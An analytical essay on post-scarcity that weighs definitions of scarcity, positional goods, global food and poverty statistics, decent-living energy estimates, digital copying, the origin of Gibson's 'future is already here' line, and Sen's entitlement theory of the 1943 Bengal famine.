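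No technology can meet the choice threshold while time is finite and people want to do more than they have time for. Robbins did allow for creatures with so few wants that every good was free to them. A man who wants only to fish and sleep, and has time for both, comes close, but he does so by wanting little, which people could do long before there were machines.

Buechner complains that Robbins never defined "scarce", and that a concept covering every good "isolates nothing". He also denies that scarcity makes people choose, because even if wishing made things so, they would still have to choose what to wish for. He defines scarcity as a lack of means that is difficult or impossible to put right, as when soldiers run out of bullets in battle. He concludes that goods on sale in a normal market are not scarce, because a person who runs out of salt can buy more.

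This works for salt, but Buechner adds that people who cannot pay for a good do not count as demanding it. By his definition, a family that cannot afford dinner faces no scarcity of food as long as the shops are full. Neither definition helps tell a post-scarcity economy from an ordinary one, because ordinary markets ended Buechner's kind of scarcity long ago, and Robbins's kind will last as long as people have more plans than time.

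### Post-scarcity without machines

Aaron Benanav, a historian of work, doubts that full automation is coming and asks whether post-scarcity is possible without it. *Necessity and Freedom*, a chapter of his 2020 book, traces a tradition of writers who thought it was. They wanted to divide life into a realm of necessity, in which people do the work that keeps everyone alive, and a realm of freedom, in which they do as they please.

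In Aristotle's account, slaves did the necessary work so that citizens could be free. He thought this unavoidable because tools could not work by themselves. In Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), citizens share the necessary work and use their remaining time to cultivate their minds. They have no money or private property, although they still keep some slaves. In 1840, Étienne Cabet, a French writer inspired by More, added machines to shorten the work. Marx argued that ordinary people would have to create such a society themselves, and the anarchist Peter Kropotkin proposed running it through voluntary associations. The American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois estimated that three to six hours of necessary work per person would be enough.

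Writers in the technological tradition start with a machine, such as the replicator in *Star Trek*, and ask how society should adapt to it. Benanav instead imagines a society in which everyone has good health care, education and welfare, and asks which technical changes that would require. He also criticises recent writers on automation for proposing to hand out money, whereas the older tradition wanted to replace money and private property with planned cooperation.

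Sharing work among more people does not reduce the total amount. Suppose 50 of a village's 100 adults do all the necessary work, at 40 hours a week each. If all 100 took part, each would work 20 hours. Dishwashing is easy to share this way, but the village could halve a surgeon's hours only by training another surgeon, which takes years. The villagers would also need a way to decide which work was necessary. People now decide much of this through prices and wages, and Benanav calls central planning economically irrational and ecologically destructive. He prefers democratic associations, but no large industrial economy has yet run on them.

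The political tradition is most convincing about needs. Once a society can produce enough, meeting everyone's needs depends largely on who gets what, which laws and customs can change. However, laws and customs cannot reduce the amount of steel a bridge requires. Technologists can explain how a machine might make bridges cheap, but not why everyone would have access to them.

### Five goods against the four thresholds

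The table shows what very capable machines, and a society willing to share what they made, might achieve for five goods.

| Good | Could everyone have enough? | Could another unit cost almost nothing? | Could it take little human work? | Could people have it without giving anything up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | Yes | Nearly, with very cheap energy | Yes | No: land and grain have other uses |
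| A copied song | Yes, with a device to play it | Yes, already | Yes, for the copy | Nearly, but listening takes time |
| A nurse's attention | Yes, with enough nurses | No | No | No: other patients wait |
| A house by the sea | Shelter, yes; a sea view, no | The building, perhaps; the plot, no | Yes, for the building | No: each plot holds only so many homes |
| An hour of one's own time | Yes, if work and chores leave enough | No: nobody can make another | Yes, if machines do the chores | No |

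A society could pass the needs threshold for bread without passing the others. A person can eat only so much, so everyone could have enough even while bakers charged for each loaf, as long as people without money got bread some other way. The copied song has already passed the price threshold, but free songs don't meet the need for food.

Whether machines could end the scarcity of nursing depends on what the patient wants. A good enough robot might do if she wants her medicine on time and help getting out of bed. But if she wants another person to sit with her, a machine can't replace that person, because the human work is part of what she wants.

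The house by the sea combines two goods, a building and its location. Robots might put up the building for very little money, but they could not fit a thousand houses on a beach with room for a hundred. Similarly, machines can give people more free time by doing the laundry, but nobody can make the day longer.

### What would stay scarce

The beach plot is a positional good. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. People value such goods because others have less of them, or because there is only one best place. The reference entry *positional economy* lists top jobs, desirable neighbourhoods and front seats at the opera as examples. Claassen (2009), in *Scarcity*, explains that Hirsch had two kinds in mind. People want some positional goods, such as luxury watches, as a mark of distinction. Others, such as quiet beaches, lose their value when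 they get crowded.

In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his book, Hirsch argues that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access or leadership. Suppose 1,000 households want to live on a bay with 100 plots, and each would spend up to a fifth of its income to do so. The richest 100 households get the plots. If everyone's income rises tenfold, the price of a plot also rises about tenfold, and the same 100 households live there.

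In *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, Lee (2016) accepts that the supply of some goods is inherently limited but finds Hirsch "needlessly gloomy" about it. Hirsch was right that not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons, the fashionable seaside district near New York. But tastes differ, and if the 1,000 households preferred ten different bays of the same size, all of them could live by the sea. This reply fails when everyone has to compete in the same ranking, such as an examination that decides who gets the good jobs.

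Wenger thinks the planet has enough land to meet everyone's needs. If so, the land that stays scarce is mainly in the best places, such as coasts, city centres and streets near good schools.

The economist Alex Imas, who wrote the MIT FutureTech essay about Starbucks, thinks human presence will become one of the main things people pay for. He expects that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will become richer and spend more of their income on what he calls the relational sector, where the person providing a service is part of its value. His examples include teachers, nurses, therapists and craftspeople. These services would stay relatively expensive, as haircuts do in Baumol's account, so they would take up even more of people's spending.

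In experiments, Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, picked at random, could not have it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone. In a study Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints that the researchers described as involving different amounts of AI. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but 21 per cent to that of an AI-generated one. Imas suggests that AI makes a work feel easy to reproduce no matter how few copies exist.

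These results are good evidence that people value exclusivity, but weaker evidence about demand for human nurses. Patients who want a nurse's company don't usually want it because other patients lack it. The print study also tested the effect of what bidders were told about the work, so a seller who lied about using AI might collect the same premium. Imas adds that in 2022 the richest fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and that the gap was much wider for in-person dining, entertainment and education. But the gap may be wider there because these are luxuries, regardless of whether people or machines provide them.

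Imas concedes that workers' share of total income may fall, and he thinks his account fits rich countries better than poor ones that depend on exporting commodities. His account also assumes that customers have money. If most people lost their wages and received nothing to replace them, a few rich owners could not employ them all, because each owner has limited time to eat in restaurants or get massages.

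Human attention might even become easier to get if machines took over most factory and office work, because many more people would have time to look after one another. Particular people would remain scarce, since a child has only one or two parents and the best violin teacher in town can take only so many students. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, a response to Imas, suggests that relational jobs would go to people with the right relationships, which would disadvantage anyone who had few.

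Energy and computing power would remain limited too. *The End of Scarcity*, an essay on the website of the Mises Institute, an American free-market institute, uses the leading AI laboratories as an example. They have to divide their computers between training larger models, safety research and serving customers, and when they learn to use them more efficiently, they attempt more. Even a civilisation that captured all the energy of its star would receive a finite amount each second, and might have to choose between travelling to other stars and running vast simulations.

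A finite supply can be more than enough for a given purpose. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries thousands of times as much energy as people now use, so it could in principle heat and light every home many times over. Unlike homes, machines that build more machines have no natural limit on how much they need.

Machines cannot make authority over other people plentiful. Two people cannot both have the final say on the same decision, and a title that everyone holds gives no one higher rank. Whoever controlled the machines would also have a great deal of power over people who depended on the machines' output.

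### Which kind of post-scarcity the objections refute

Some sceptics dismiss post-scarcity altogether. They point out that people still die of things that cost a few thousand dollars per life to prevent, although the world is rich enough to pay, and that people in rich countries work far more than the fifteen hours a week Keynes predicted. They think this is because people compete for money, power and status and find meaning in their work, which greater output would not change. They add that space, energy, security, status, health and long life will never be abundant. They see the promise of abundance mostly as a way to placate people who are about to lose their jobs and influence, and say nobody has a plan for getting the goods to them.

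Defenders answer some of these points well. Health doesn't belong on the list, because a healthy person needs only upkeep, while anyone can always use more space or energy. Greater wealth has changed a good deal, since many people who would have starved a century ago now survive. Retired people often find purpose without a job, and most people have always sought respect mainly from family, friends and neighbours, not from the whole world. One defender would even be content for a tiny elite to hold almost all the wealth and status, provided everyone else had food, housing and free time.

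Distribution is a harder problem for the defenders. Films and software cost almost nothing to copy, but copyright still lets their owners charge for them, so abundance alone is unlikely to make flats free.

The sceptics therefore have a good case that greater output will not reach everyone automatically and will not satisfy the desire for status. But they do not show that a society could never meet everyone's basic needs, and some accept that AI could greatly improve everyone's standard of living. Keynes excluded relative needs from his forecast, so it does not fail just because status stays scarce.

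The Mises Institute's essay concedes even more, accepting that machines may end hunger and automate labour. It predicts a "post-old-scarcity" world in which people still face trade-offs, but it counts scarcity as present whenever someone cannot have every outcome they prefer at once. That is very close to Robbins's definition, and it almost guarantees the conclusion. The argument refutes anyone who promises an end to all choices, but it does not show that the needs, price and labour thresholds cannot be met. The essay also predicts that new ambitions will replace satisfied wants. That may well be right, but someone choosing which star to visit is much better off than someone choosing between rent and food.

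Positional goods make the needs threshold harder to meet in one respect, because some needs depend on what other people have. A job applicant needs an internet connection once employers stop accepting letters, and may need a degree once most other applicants have one. Cheap technology can give everyone a connection, but if a degree matters mainly because it puts its holder ahead of others, giving one to everyone would only lead employers to ask for something more. Some basic needs therefore change over time, even though the amount of bread a person needs has hardly changed since Keynes wrote.

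## Has post-scarcity already arrived?

Several writers say that post-scarcity has arrived. They mostly mean that people can already produce enough for everyone's basic needs, which is a lower threshold than goods being free or people no longer having to choose between them. But they refer to different goods and different people, and some count things that nobody has made yet.

### What the claims are

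*We Live in a Post-Scarcity Society*, a post on LessWrong, argues that staple food no longer limits how many people can live. According to the post, populations used to grow until food ran short, so most people lived close to starvation. In Japan's Edo period, people measured wealth in *koku*, and one koku was in theory enough rice to feed a man for a year. The post's author now pays $50 for a 50-pound bag of rice and could live on rice alone for $450 a year, in a country that produces $64,000 per person each year. The post acknowledges that some people still go without.

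In a 2016 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Brad DeLong claimed post-scarcity only for food in high-income countries. Georgian England was the richest society there had ever been, yet the boys the Marine Society sent to sea were 15 centimetres shorter than the sons of the gentry. Today, DeLong wrote, about 1 per cent of American workers can grow enough food for the whole country, and another 1 per cent can deliver it. Most other food workers make meals tastier or more convenient.

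In *The First Task for Prosperity Is Ending Artificial Scarcity*, the blogger Ian Welsh says the world has more empty homes than homeless people and more food than everyone needs. He calls the remaining scarcity artificial and thinks people have had the means to care for everyone for at least a century. Richard Murphy, a British accountant, similarly argues on his blog, Tax Research UK, that markets restrict supply to keep prices high.

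Welsh and Murphy both count goods that people could make along with goods that already exist. Welsh says we either have a surplus of every necessity or could create one. Murphy says Britain could house everyone decently, but concedes that the building materials "may not exist at this moment". These are claims about productive capacity, which can't meet people's needs until the goods are made.

Murphy's evidence for deliberate scarcity is uneven. He says drug companies don't want cures because treatments earn more. But in 2013 American regulators approved sofosbuvir, a drug that cures most people of hepatitis C when they take it with other medicines, and its maker charged $84,000 for a twelve-week course. The company clearly found a cure profitable, although the price kept many patients from getting it. One of Murphy's readers had a better example. In 1652, the Dutch East India Company began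 uprooting clove trees it did not own.

The legal scholar Mauritz Kop makes the boldest claim, writing in *Abundance and Equality* (2022) that the technology-driven post-scarcity society "is upon us". He credits ten technologies, including 3D printing, nuclear fusion and blockchain, but soon adds that technology will end scarcity "not everywhere or for everybody". His main evidence is that globalisation, digitisation and competition have pushed many prices down towards marginal cost. This shows that markets are competitive, but not that goods are abundant. If a flat costs £150,000 to build and sells for the same amount, its price equals its marginal cost, yet most people still can't buy it without a loan.

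People were making such claims sixty years ago. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson told Canadian radio listeners in 1965 that the most advanced capitalist countries already produced more commodities than they knew what to do with. *The Original Affluent Society and the Culture of Scarcity* (Xenos, 2021) quotes him and the philosopher André Gorz, who wrote in 1967 that the United States had virtually established the technical conditions for ending scarcity. Both men were right to limit their claims to rich countries, since about 60 per cent of the world's people were extremely poor in 1950, according to *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026).

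### Is there enough food?

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates how much food reaches people in each country. It adds imports to the harvest, subtracts exports, animal feed, seed, losses and industrial uses such as biofuel, and divides the rest by the population. FAO's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023* put the world average at 3,016 kilocalories per person per day in 2023, the first year above 3,000. The average person, counting children, needs about 2,350. The UK government also concludes that the world has enough food for everyone, in both volume and energy.

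Our World in Data's *Daily per capita caloric supply* (2026) points out that people don't eat all the food that reaches shops and kitchens, so the margin is smaller than these figures suggest. The UN Environment Programme estimated that shops, restaurants and households threw away 19 per cent of this food by weight in 2022. If the same share of calories was lost, about 2,440 would remain, only 4 per cent more than people need. With no other food to spare, people would have to share it almost perfectly for everyone to have enough.

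But a lot more could be spared, because animals eat much of the grain. Only 45 per cent of the world's cereals go directly to food, and they provide about 1,280 kilocalories per person per day. Another 35 per cent goes to animals. At the same rate, that grain would provide about 1,000 kilocalories. People who gave up meat, eggs and milk would lose about 500, so they would have a net gain of at least 500 without farming any more land. They would also lose over a third of their protein and have to replace it with grain and beans.

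Food energy is therefore plentiful on average, even in Africa, where the average of 2,556 kilocalories exceeds the average need, but many people still don't get enough. The access figures below are for 2025.

| | Food supply per person per day (2023) | People who are hungry | Share with moderate or severe food insecurity | Share who cannot afford a healthy diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,556 kcal | 309 million | 56.6% | 66.6% |
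| Asia | 2,991 kcal | 292 million | 20.3% | 29% |
| World | 3,016 kcal | 645 million | 25.8% | 32.7% |

People are food insecure, in this sense, if they sometimes have to settle for less or worse food. Hunger fell for the third year in a row, to 7.8 per cent of the world's population, according to FAO's *UN report* (2026). Even so, 510 to 520 million people are projected to be hungry in 2030.

FAO estimates hunger from food supply rather than by asking people whether they have eaten. It takes the average supply, estimates how unevenly people share it, and calculates how many fall below a minimum. This makes the total uncertain, and the European Commission's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026) gives a range of 608 to 696 million people. The hunger figures depend on the supply figures, so if FAO has overestimated a country's harvest, it has probably underestimated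 its hunger.

Some 645 million people go hungry. Murphy says that people everywhere are fed except where governments have decided to create shortages, which would mean that government decisions caused all of this hunger. FAO's chief economist, Máximo Torero, also blames conflict, high prices and economic shocks, some of which no government chose.

The LessWrong post's claim is consistent with these figures, but only because the claim is so modest. In the United Nations' *Press Conference by Máximo Torero* (2026), Torero said that Africa's population grows by about 2.3 per cent a year, although a fifth of Africans are hungry. At that rate the population would double in about thirty years, so it is plainly still growing even though hundreds of millions of people don't have enough to eat.

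Living on rice is also a poor standard. The rice costs $450 a year, or $1.23 a day. A healthy diet cost about three and a half times as much in 2025, an average of $4.28 a day in dollars adjusted for each country's prices, and 2.7 billion people could not afford it.

DeLong's claim, which covers nutrients as well as calories, holds up better. Kassel (2023), in *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment*, reports that American farms provided 2.6 million jobs in 2022, or 1.2 per cent of the total. Rich countries clearly produce enough food. Access is nearly universal, though about 7 per cent of people in Northern America, Europe and Oceania cannot afford a healthy diet.

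Elsewhere, growing food still takes a great deal of work. Some 892 million people worked in agriculture in 2022, or 26 per cent of the world's workers, down from 40 per cent in 2000, according to Vision IAS's *Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) Released 'Statistical Yearbook 2024'* (2024). The United States has one farm job for about every 128 residents. At that ratio, 62 million people could farm for the whole world. This only roughly indicates what machinery can do, because American farmers have an unusual amount of good land, and the count leaves out the people who make their tractors and fertiliser. Still, most of the world's farm workers use their hands or simple tools for work that machines already do in other countries.

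### How far would the world's income go?

The World Bank (2026) counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day at 2021 prices, again adjusted for what a dollar buys in each country. In 2026, 811 million people are extremely poor, or about one in ten, according to the *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). The number has fallen from around 2.3 billion in 1990, but the extreme poverty rate has not improved since 2019.

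Raising everyone to that line would take roughly half of 1 per cent of the world's consumption. People in extreme poverty live on an average of $1.95 a day, compared with $22 for the world as a whole, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. They are therefore an average of $1.05 a day short of the line, which comes to about $310 billion a year for 811 million people. This excludes the cost of finding people and getting the money to them.

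Whether there is enough for everyone depends largely on what standard of living counts as enough. If the world's consumption were shared equally, each person would get $22 a day. That would be over seven times the extreme poverty line and well above $8.30 a day, which 3.7 billion people currently live below. But it would be $6 short of the $28 a day that the World Bank uses to measure how far people are from a dignified and secure life.

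On this last measure, the world does not yet produce enough. The shortfall is probably smaller than it looks, because household surveys mostly leave out free schooling and health care. Sharing the total equally would also change its size, because people would change how much they worked and invested.

One reader of the LessWrong post suggested a simpler test. In a post-scarcity society, you would be fairly content to be born as anybody. At present, you would have about a 45 per cent chance of living on less than $8.30 a day.

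### Could everyone live decently with today's technology?

Money is an awkward measure of capacity because the resources used to build a yacht can't simply be used to build a clinic of the same price. Some researchers avoid this problem by listing what a decent life requires and then working out how much energy or material it would take to provide it.

Joel Millward-Hopkins and three colleagues did this for energy in *Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy* (2020). Their list covers food, a home, clothes, health care, schooling, transport and communication. For each item, they set a quantity and multiplied it by the energy needed to make it and run it, with allowances for each country's climate and how spread out its people are. Some of the quantities are:

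- about 15 square metres of floor space per person, kept at around 20°C all year
- 50 litres of clean water a day, 15 of them warm enough for washing
- a computer with internet access
- 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel a year
- education from the ages of 5 to 19

They found that this would take 15.3 gigajoules of energy per person per year. That is about 11.6 kilowatt-hours a day for everything a person uses, including a share of hospitals and of the steel in buses. The total for the roughly 10 billion people they expected in 2050 is 149 exajoules a year, over 60 per cent less than the world used when they wrote.

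The total is so low because everyone in the scenario uses the most efficient technology available. They live in very well insulated homes, travel largely by public transport and eat few animal products. The technology exists, but most of the homes have not been built. A family of four would have 60 square metres, a great improvement for many people and a sharp reduction for many others. The scenario also assumes that hardly anyone consumes more than the decent minimum.

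In a conclusion that a reader of Tax Research UK quotes at length, Millward-Hopkins and his colleagues say that avoiding ecological collapse "does not, in theory, preclude" decent living for everyone. But they studied only energy, and they say the results are of limited use for guiding policy in any particular country.

Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan extended the approach to materials in *How Much Growth Is Required to Achieve Good Lives for All?* (2024). They combined earlier estimates of the energy and materials needed for a similar list of goods, and compared the totals with current world use. They concluded that 8.5 billion people could have decent living standards with about 30 per cent of current energy and resource use. The rest would be available for things such as better public facilities and scientific research. They argue that poor countries need to build up the industries that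 meet basic needs, and that rich countries don't need more growth overall.

The 30 per cent figure is near the optimistic end. The world extracts roughly 100 billion tonnes of materials a year, so 30 per cent would give 8.5 billion people about 3.5 tonnes each. In 2023, Vélez-Henao and Pauliuk estimated that decent living takes about 6 tonnes per person, with a range from 3 to 14 depending on diet, housing and technology. Providing 6 tonnes each would take about half of what the world now extracts, but 14 tonnes each would take more than all of it. There is therefore enough material at the central estimate, but not if the same goods are provided in wasteful ways.

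Equality is the more doubtful assumption. Millward-Hopkins returned to it in 2022, in *Inequality Can Double the Energy Required to Secure Universal Decent Living*. He found that even if incomes were only as unequal as people say is fair, the energy needed to bring everyone up to the minimum would rise by 40 per cent, because those above the minimum would use more. Much greater inequality could double it. Applying those increases to the original 149 exajoules gives totals of about 210 and 300, both still below current use. So the case for capacity holds even with considerable inequality, as long as everyone has efficient homes and transport.

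Kikstra and colleagues estimated in 2021 that building the missing homes, roads and other structures by 2040 would also take about 12 exajoules of energy a year, which is small compared with the totals above. The World Bank estimates that ending extreme poverty, a much less demanding goal, would add less than 5 per cent to global emissions.

These studies found that there would be enough energy and materials to give everyone a decent life, but none found that such a life is available to everyone now. Providing it would still require training doctors, replacing hundreds of millions of homes and persuading many people to live with less. Welsh and Murphy seem to be right about food today, and may be right about housing and health care in a few decades if countries set out to provide them.

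### Affluence before farming

In an essay first published in French in 1968, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called hunter-gatherers the original affluent society. He reasoned that people are affluent if they can easily satisfy their wants, either by producing a lot or by wanting little. He called the second way the "Zen road to affluence" and said that it brings plenty "with a low standard of living". In his view, modern economies create scarcity by treating wants as infinite.

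This is close to Robbins's creature with so few wants that every good is free. The idea is consistent, but the evidence fits it less well. Sahlins relied partly on Richard Lee's study of the !Kung in the Kalahari desert, where adults spent only two or three days a week getting food. When Lee later included toolmaking and housework, the total came to about 40 hours a week. Child mortality is a bigger problem. Gurven and Kaplan found in 2007 that about two in five children in the hunter-gatherer groups they studied died before the age of fifteen. Their parents surely wanted them to live, so even if they wanted few possessions, they had an important want they could not meet.

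Xenos draws a more useful lesson from the essay. Macpherson had said that scarcity was a human construction that modern technology had made unnecessary. Xenos replies that market societies keep producing new needs, partly because people imitate those of higher status, so producing more will not by itself end the feeling of scarcity. This explains well why people in rich countries rarely say they have reached post-scarcity, but it applies much less to basic needs, such as a child's need for antibiotics.

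### Goods that people can copy

The case that post-scarcity has arrived is strongest for digital goods. The LessWrong post points out that the internet offers better information and entertainment for free than anyone could get in the 1940s. Like the copied song, a Wikipedia article costs almost nothing to supply to one more person.

A reader of the post added that people often stop tracking how much of something they use long before the supply becomes infinite. Internet providers used to charge for each unit of data, and many now charge a flat rate for a given speed. The network still has limited capacity and slows down when too many people use it at once, but most customers don't ration the pages they read.

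Yet sellers can limit access to a file that anyone could copy. In 2011, the publisher HarperCollins began selling libraries e-books that expired after 26 loans. Libraries have to replace printed books because they wear out, but these e-books expired because the contract ended, even though the files had not deteriorated.

Welsh and Murphy's idea of artificial scarcity fits digital goods such as e-books much better than housing. Landowners may keep house prices up, but building houses also takes materials, whereas the limit on the supply of an e-book is almost entirely legal. Kop therefore asks whether intellectual property, which he calls a scarcity-based institution, still suits such goods.

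Publishers reasonably answer that someone has to pay for the first copy. Donations pay for Wikipedia, and taxes and advertising pay for much else, but many authors and film-makers still depend on charging for copies. Making everything free might give people unlimited access to existing books but lead to fewer new ones.

Access also requires a device, electricity and a connection. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. AI services are less clear-cut than books or songs, because a chatbot uses computing power for every answer. Digital goods have met the price threshold for people who are online, where the law or the owner lets them copy freely.

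### Which claims hold

| Claim | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staple food no longer limits how many people can live | Nearly everywhere | It is compatible with 645 million hungry people |
| Food is no longer scarce in rich countries | Production, and most residents' access | The 7% or so who cannot afford a healthy diet |
| The world has enough of every necessity | Food energy now; homes and health care possibly later | Anyone who needs a home or a doctor today |
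| Technology has ended scarcity | Freely copied files, for people online | Most physical goods and personal care |
| Hunter-gatherers were affluent | Everyday wants, where these were few | Medicine and children's survival |

None of these claims involves machines becoming more intelligent than people. Sahlins's hunters had no machines, and Welsh thinks we have had the means to care for everyone for at least a century. Tractors, fertiliser and better seed allowed 1 per cent of American workers to feed the country. Only Kop includes AI, as one of his ten technologies, and his argument doesn't require it to outthink people or improve itself.

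The growth behind these claims has also been slow. The world's food supply per person rose by about 0.5 per cent a year between 2010 and 2023, and average consumption has risen by about 1.5 per cent a year since 1990. The usual thresholds for an economic singularity are growth of 20 or 30 per cent a year. All five claims could be completely true even if there were no superintelligence, intelligence explosion or break in economic growth, and people could still forecast things like next year's harvest.

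## Does unequal access show that post-scarcity is here or that it is not?

The world produces enough food energy for everyone, yet about 645 million people are hungry. Some writers take the food supply as proof that post-scarcity has arrived, and others take the hunger as proof that it hasn't. Unequal access rules out post-scarcity if the term means that everyone has enough, but not if it means only that enough is produced.

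### Where the line comes from

The line isn't from Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer*, though many people think it is. In *Famous quotes from nowhere*, Hargittai (2004) asked readers of a blog for the source, and the sociologist Barry Wellman replied that he had heard Gibson say it in a National Public Radio programme on 30 November 1999. Gibson introduced it with "As I've said many times", so he had said it before. The same programme also touched on Vinge's singularity, according to a listener's summary by Aegis (1999), *Talk of the Nation, 11-30-99*.

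Quotation researchers found the line in newspapers from 1995. O'Toole (2010), in *Modern Proverb*, cites a September article in which John Perry Barlow, a campaigner for internet freedoms, credits it to Gibson. Shapiro (2010), in a reply under the same title, cites a June article that credits someone called Doug Kalish. Meyerson Strategy's *Back in 1993, ‘cyberspace’ pioneer William Gibson didn’t have an email address* (2016) presents a 1993 recording in which, according to the interviewer, Gibson says the line after about 1 minute 40 seconds. The quotations website WIST gives 1992 as the earliest reference but lists the original use as unconfirmed.

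Gibson told Wood (2017), in *William Gibson on tech, money and access*, that he was sure he had said the line, in conversation or possibly in an interview, and liked it enough to keep using it. He is therefore very probably the source, although there may never have been a first printed version.

### What the line can mean

People often quote the line to mean that a few users get a technology early and everyone else gets it later. Mobile phones followed this path, and Kurzweil expects most goods to do the same. A falling price and a growing share of people who own the product would be evidence for such a claim.

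The line can also mean that everyone could already have something, but someone is withholding it. The library e-books that expire after 26 loans are an example. Access to such goods widens only when someone changes the terms or the legal protection runs out.

A bleaker meaning is that some people live in plenty and the rest never will. Gibson's fiction often depicts this. In his novel *The Peripheral*, as Wood describes it, the people rich enough to survive a series of catastrophes achieve a technological singularity, then interfere by remote control in the lives of people in a trailer park. It may be impossible to extend this kind of plenty to everyone. For example, a family with ten full-time servants lives very comfortably, but the servants cannot each have ten servants too.

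Gibson did not choose between these meanings when he explained his remark. He told Scientific American's *Cities in Fact and Fiction* that it was "a very scalable observation". One can see from orbit which places have electric light, and in a skeleton which joint a surgeon has replaced. These examples show that access differs, but not whether the gap will close. In a 2000 newspaper interview, which the interviewer quoted in reply to Hargittai, Gibson said of the future that "there is no arrival point".

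### Ten people and 28,000 kilocalories

Suppose ten people each need 2,100 kilocalories a day, or 21,000 in all, and together they produce 28,000. Two of them get 5,000 each, six get 2,500 each and two get 1,500 each. The group has a third more food than it needs, but a fifth of its members do not get enough.

| Change | Total | Each of the top two | Each of the middle six | Each of the bottom two | Does anyone go short? |
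|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | Yes |
| The top two give up 1,200 | 28,000 | 4,400 | 2,500 | 2,100 | No |
| Output rises 40%, shares stay the same | 39,200 | 7,000 | 3,500 | 2,100 | No |
| Output rises 40%, the top two get all the extra | 39,200 | 10,600 | 2,500 | 1,500 | Yes |

Redistributing about 4 per cent of the food ends the shortage. Growth with fixed shares also ends it, but requires 11,200 extra kilocalories, more than nine times the amount transferred. That growth would take 17 years at 2 per cent a year, or about 15 months at the 30 per cent that many writers call explosive. Growth has the political advantage that nobody has to give anything up, but it works only if the people at the bottom get some of the extra food.

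Inequality and shortage are different. If output rises by 40 per cent and shares stay fixed, the top two still get more than three times as much as the bottom two, but nobody is hungry. So unless someone gets less than they need, unequal access doesn't refute a claim that everyone has enough.

The comfort of a few people also does not prove that there could be enough for all. If the group produced only 20,000 kilocalories, two people could still have 5,000 each while the other eight had 1,250 each, but no way of sharing the food would give everyone enough.

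The thresholds for post-scarcity fare differently when two of the ten go short in spite of the surplus.

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| The group can produce enough for everyone's needs | Yes: 28,000 is more than 21,000 |
| Everyone's needs are met | No |
| Another meal costs almost nothing to make | Yes, unless that cost is the reason they go short |
| Food takes little human work | Yes: machines may grow it while their owners keep it |
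| Nobody has to give up one thing to have another | No, and equal shares would not save it, because time would still be limited |

### How people starve when there is food

The economist Amartya Sen based his theory of famine on the gap between the food supply and the food people can get. Sen (1981) begins *Poverty and Famines* by defining starvation as "some people not having enough food to eat", and adds that a lack of food in the country is only one possible cause.

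In Sen's account, a person's endowment is whatever they own, including their ability to work. Their exchange entitlement is every combination of goods they could get by trading that endowment, producing something with it or claiming state benefits. People starve when none of those combinations includes enough food, unless charity or theft saves them. This can happen because they lose part of their endowment, as when a herder's animals die, or because what they own now buys less.

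For someone who lives by selling one thing, the most food he or she can get is

amount sold × price of what is sold / price of food

A barber can go hungry because fewer customers come, because haircuts get cheaper or because rice gets more expensive. The London Review of Books' review of *Poverty and Famines* compares a sharecropper with a farm labourer. The sharecropper receives part of the crop and can eat it, so a jump in food prices does less harm than it does to the labourer, who is paid in money and has to buy food at the new price.

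Sen's main case is the 1943 famine in Bengal, then part of British India. The official inquiry estimated about 1.5 million deaths, and Sen thinks about 3 million is closer. The inquiry blamed a serious shortage of rice, but Sen calculated from its own figures that the supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average for the previous five years, and 13 per cent above the supply in 1941, when there was no famine.

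The price of rice had changed much more. In Calcutta, a maund of rice (about 37 kilograms) cost 13 to 14 rupees in early December 1942 and 37 rupees the following August. Sen found the daily wages of unskilled farm labourers in the log books of a farm and a dairy in one rural district. In December 1941, a day's pay bought about two and a half kilograms of rice. By May 1943, wages had risen by 35 per cent but rice cost more than five times as much, so a day's pay bought about 600 grams, which often had to feed a family. The amount of rice a barber could buy with the price of a haircut fell by more than four-fifths.

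In Calcutta, the government and employers guaranteed food to more than a million workers, many of them important to the war, and to their dependants. Others had gained from wartime spending and could outbid villagers. Starving people walked to the city, where some died "in front of well-stocked food shops protected by the state". They had nothing to exchange for the food, so the shopkeepers had the right to refuse them.

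Sen similarly argues that rich countries avoid famine because they pay benefits to people without wages, and that high average incomes alone would not be enough. Unemployment in Britain and America was so high when he wrote that he expected many people would starve without these payments.

### Was there really enough rice in Bengal?

Other historians doubt that the harvest was nearly normal. In *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (2010), the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda calculates that even a usual harvest of 9 million tons gave an adult man less than 2,000 kilocalories a day. In late 1942, a cyclone and a fungus damaged the main crop, and official forecasts for some western districts were less than half the previous year's crop. An official search in 1943 found only 100,000 tons in large stores, which suggests that merchants were not hiding huge stocks. Ó Gráda concludes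 that there was a real shortfall, although nobody can measure it accurately.

Sen and Ó Gráda both blame British wartime policy for the 1943 Bengal famine but disagree about what set it off, according to the economic history blog Pseudoerasmus (2015). Sen starts with speculation and hoarding that drove up prices, while Ó Gráda starts with a poor harvest that the authorities failed to make up for. A study of soil moisture, reported in The Business Standard's *The politically induced famine of Bengal in 1943*, linked several nineteenth-century famines in Bengal to drought, but not the 1943 famine. This does little to settle the dispute, because a cyclone or a fungus can ruin a crop even when the soil is wet.

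Bengal is therefore weaker evidence of starvation amid plenty than the supply figures suggest, but it is still strong evidence that entitlements matter. Whatever caused the price of rice to rise, a day's pay bought only a quarter as much of it as before. Ó Gráda also compared 24 districts and found that deaths did not rise systematically more in those where farm output fell most, which he takes as support for Sen's approach.

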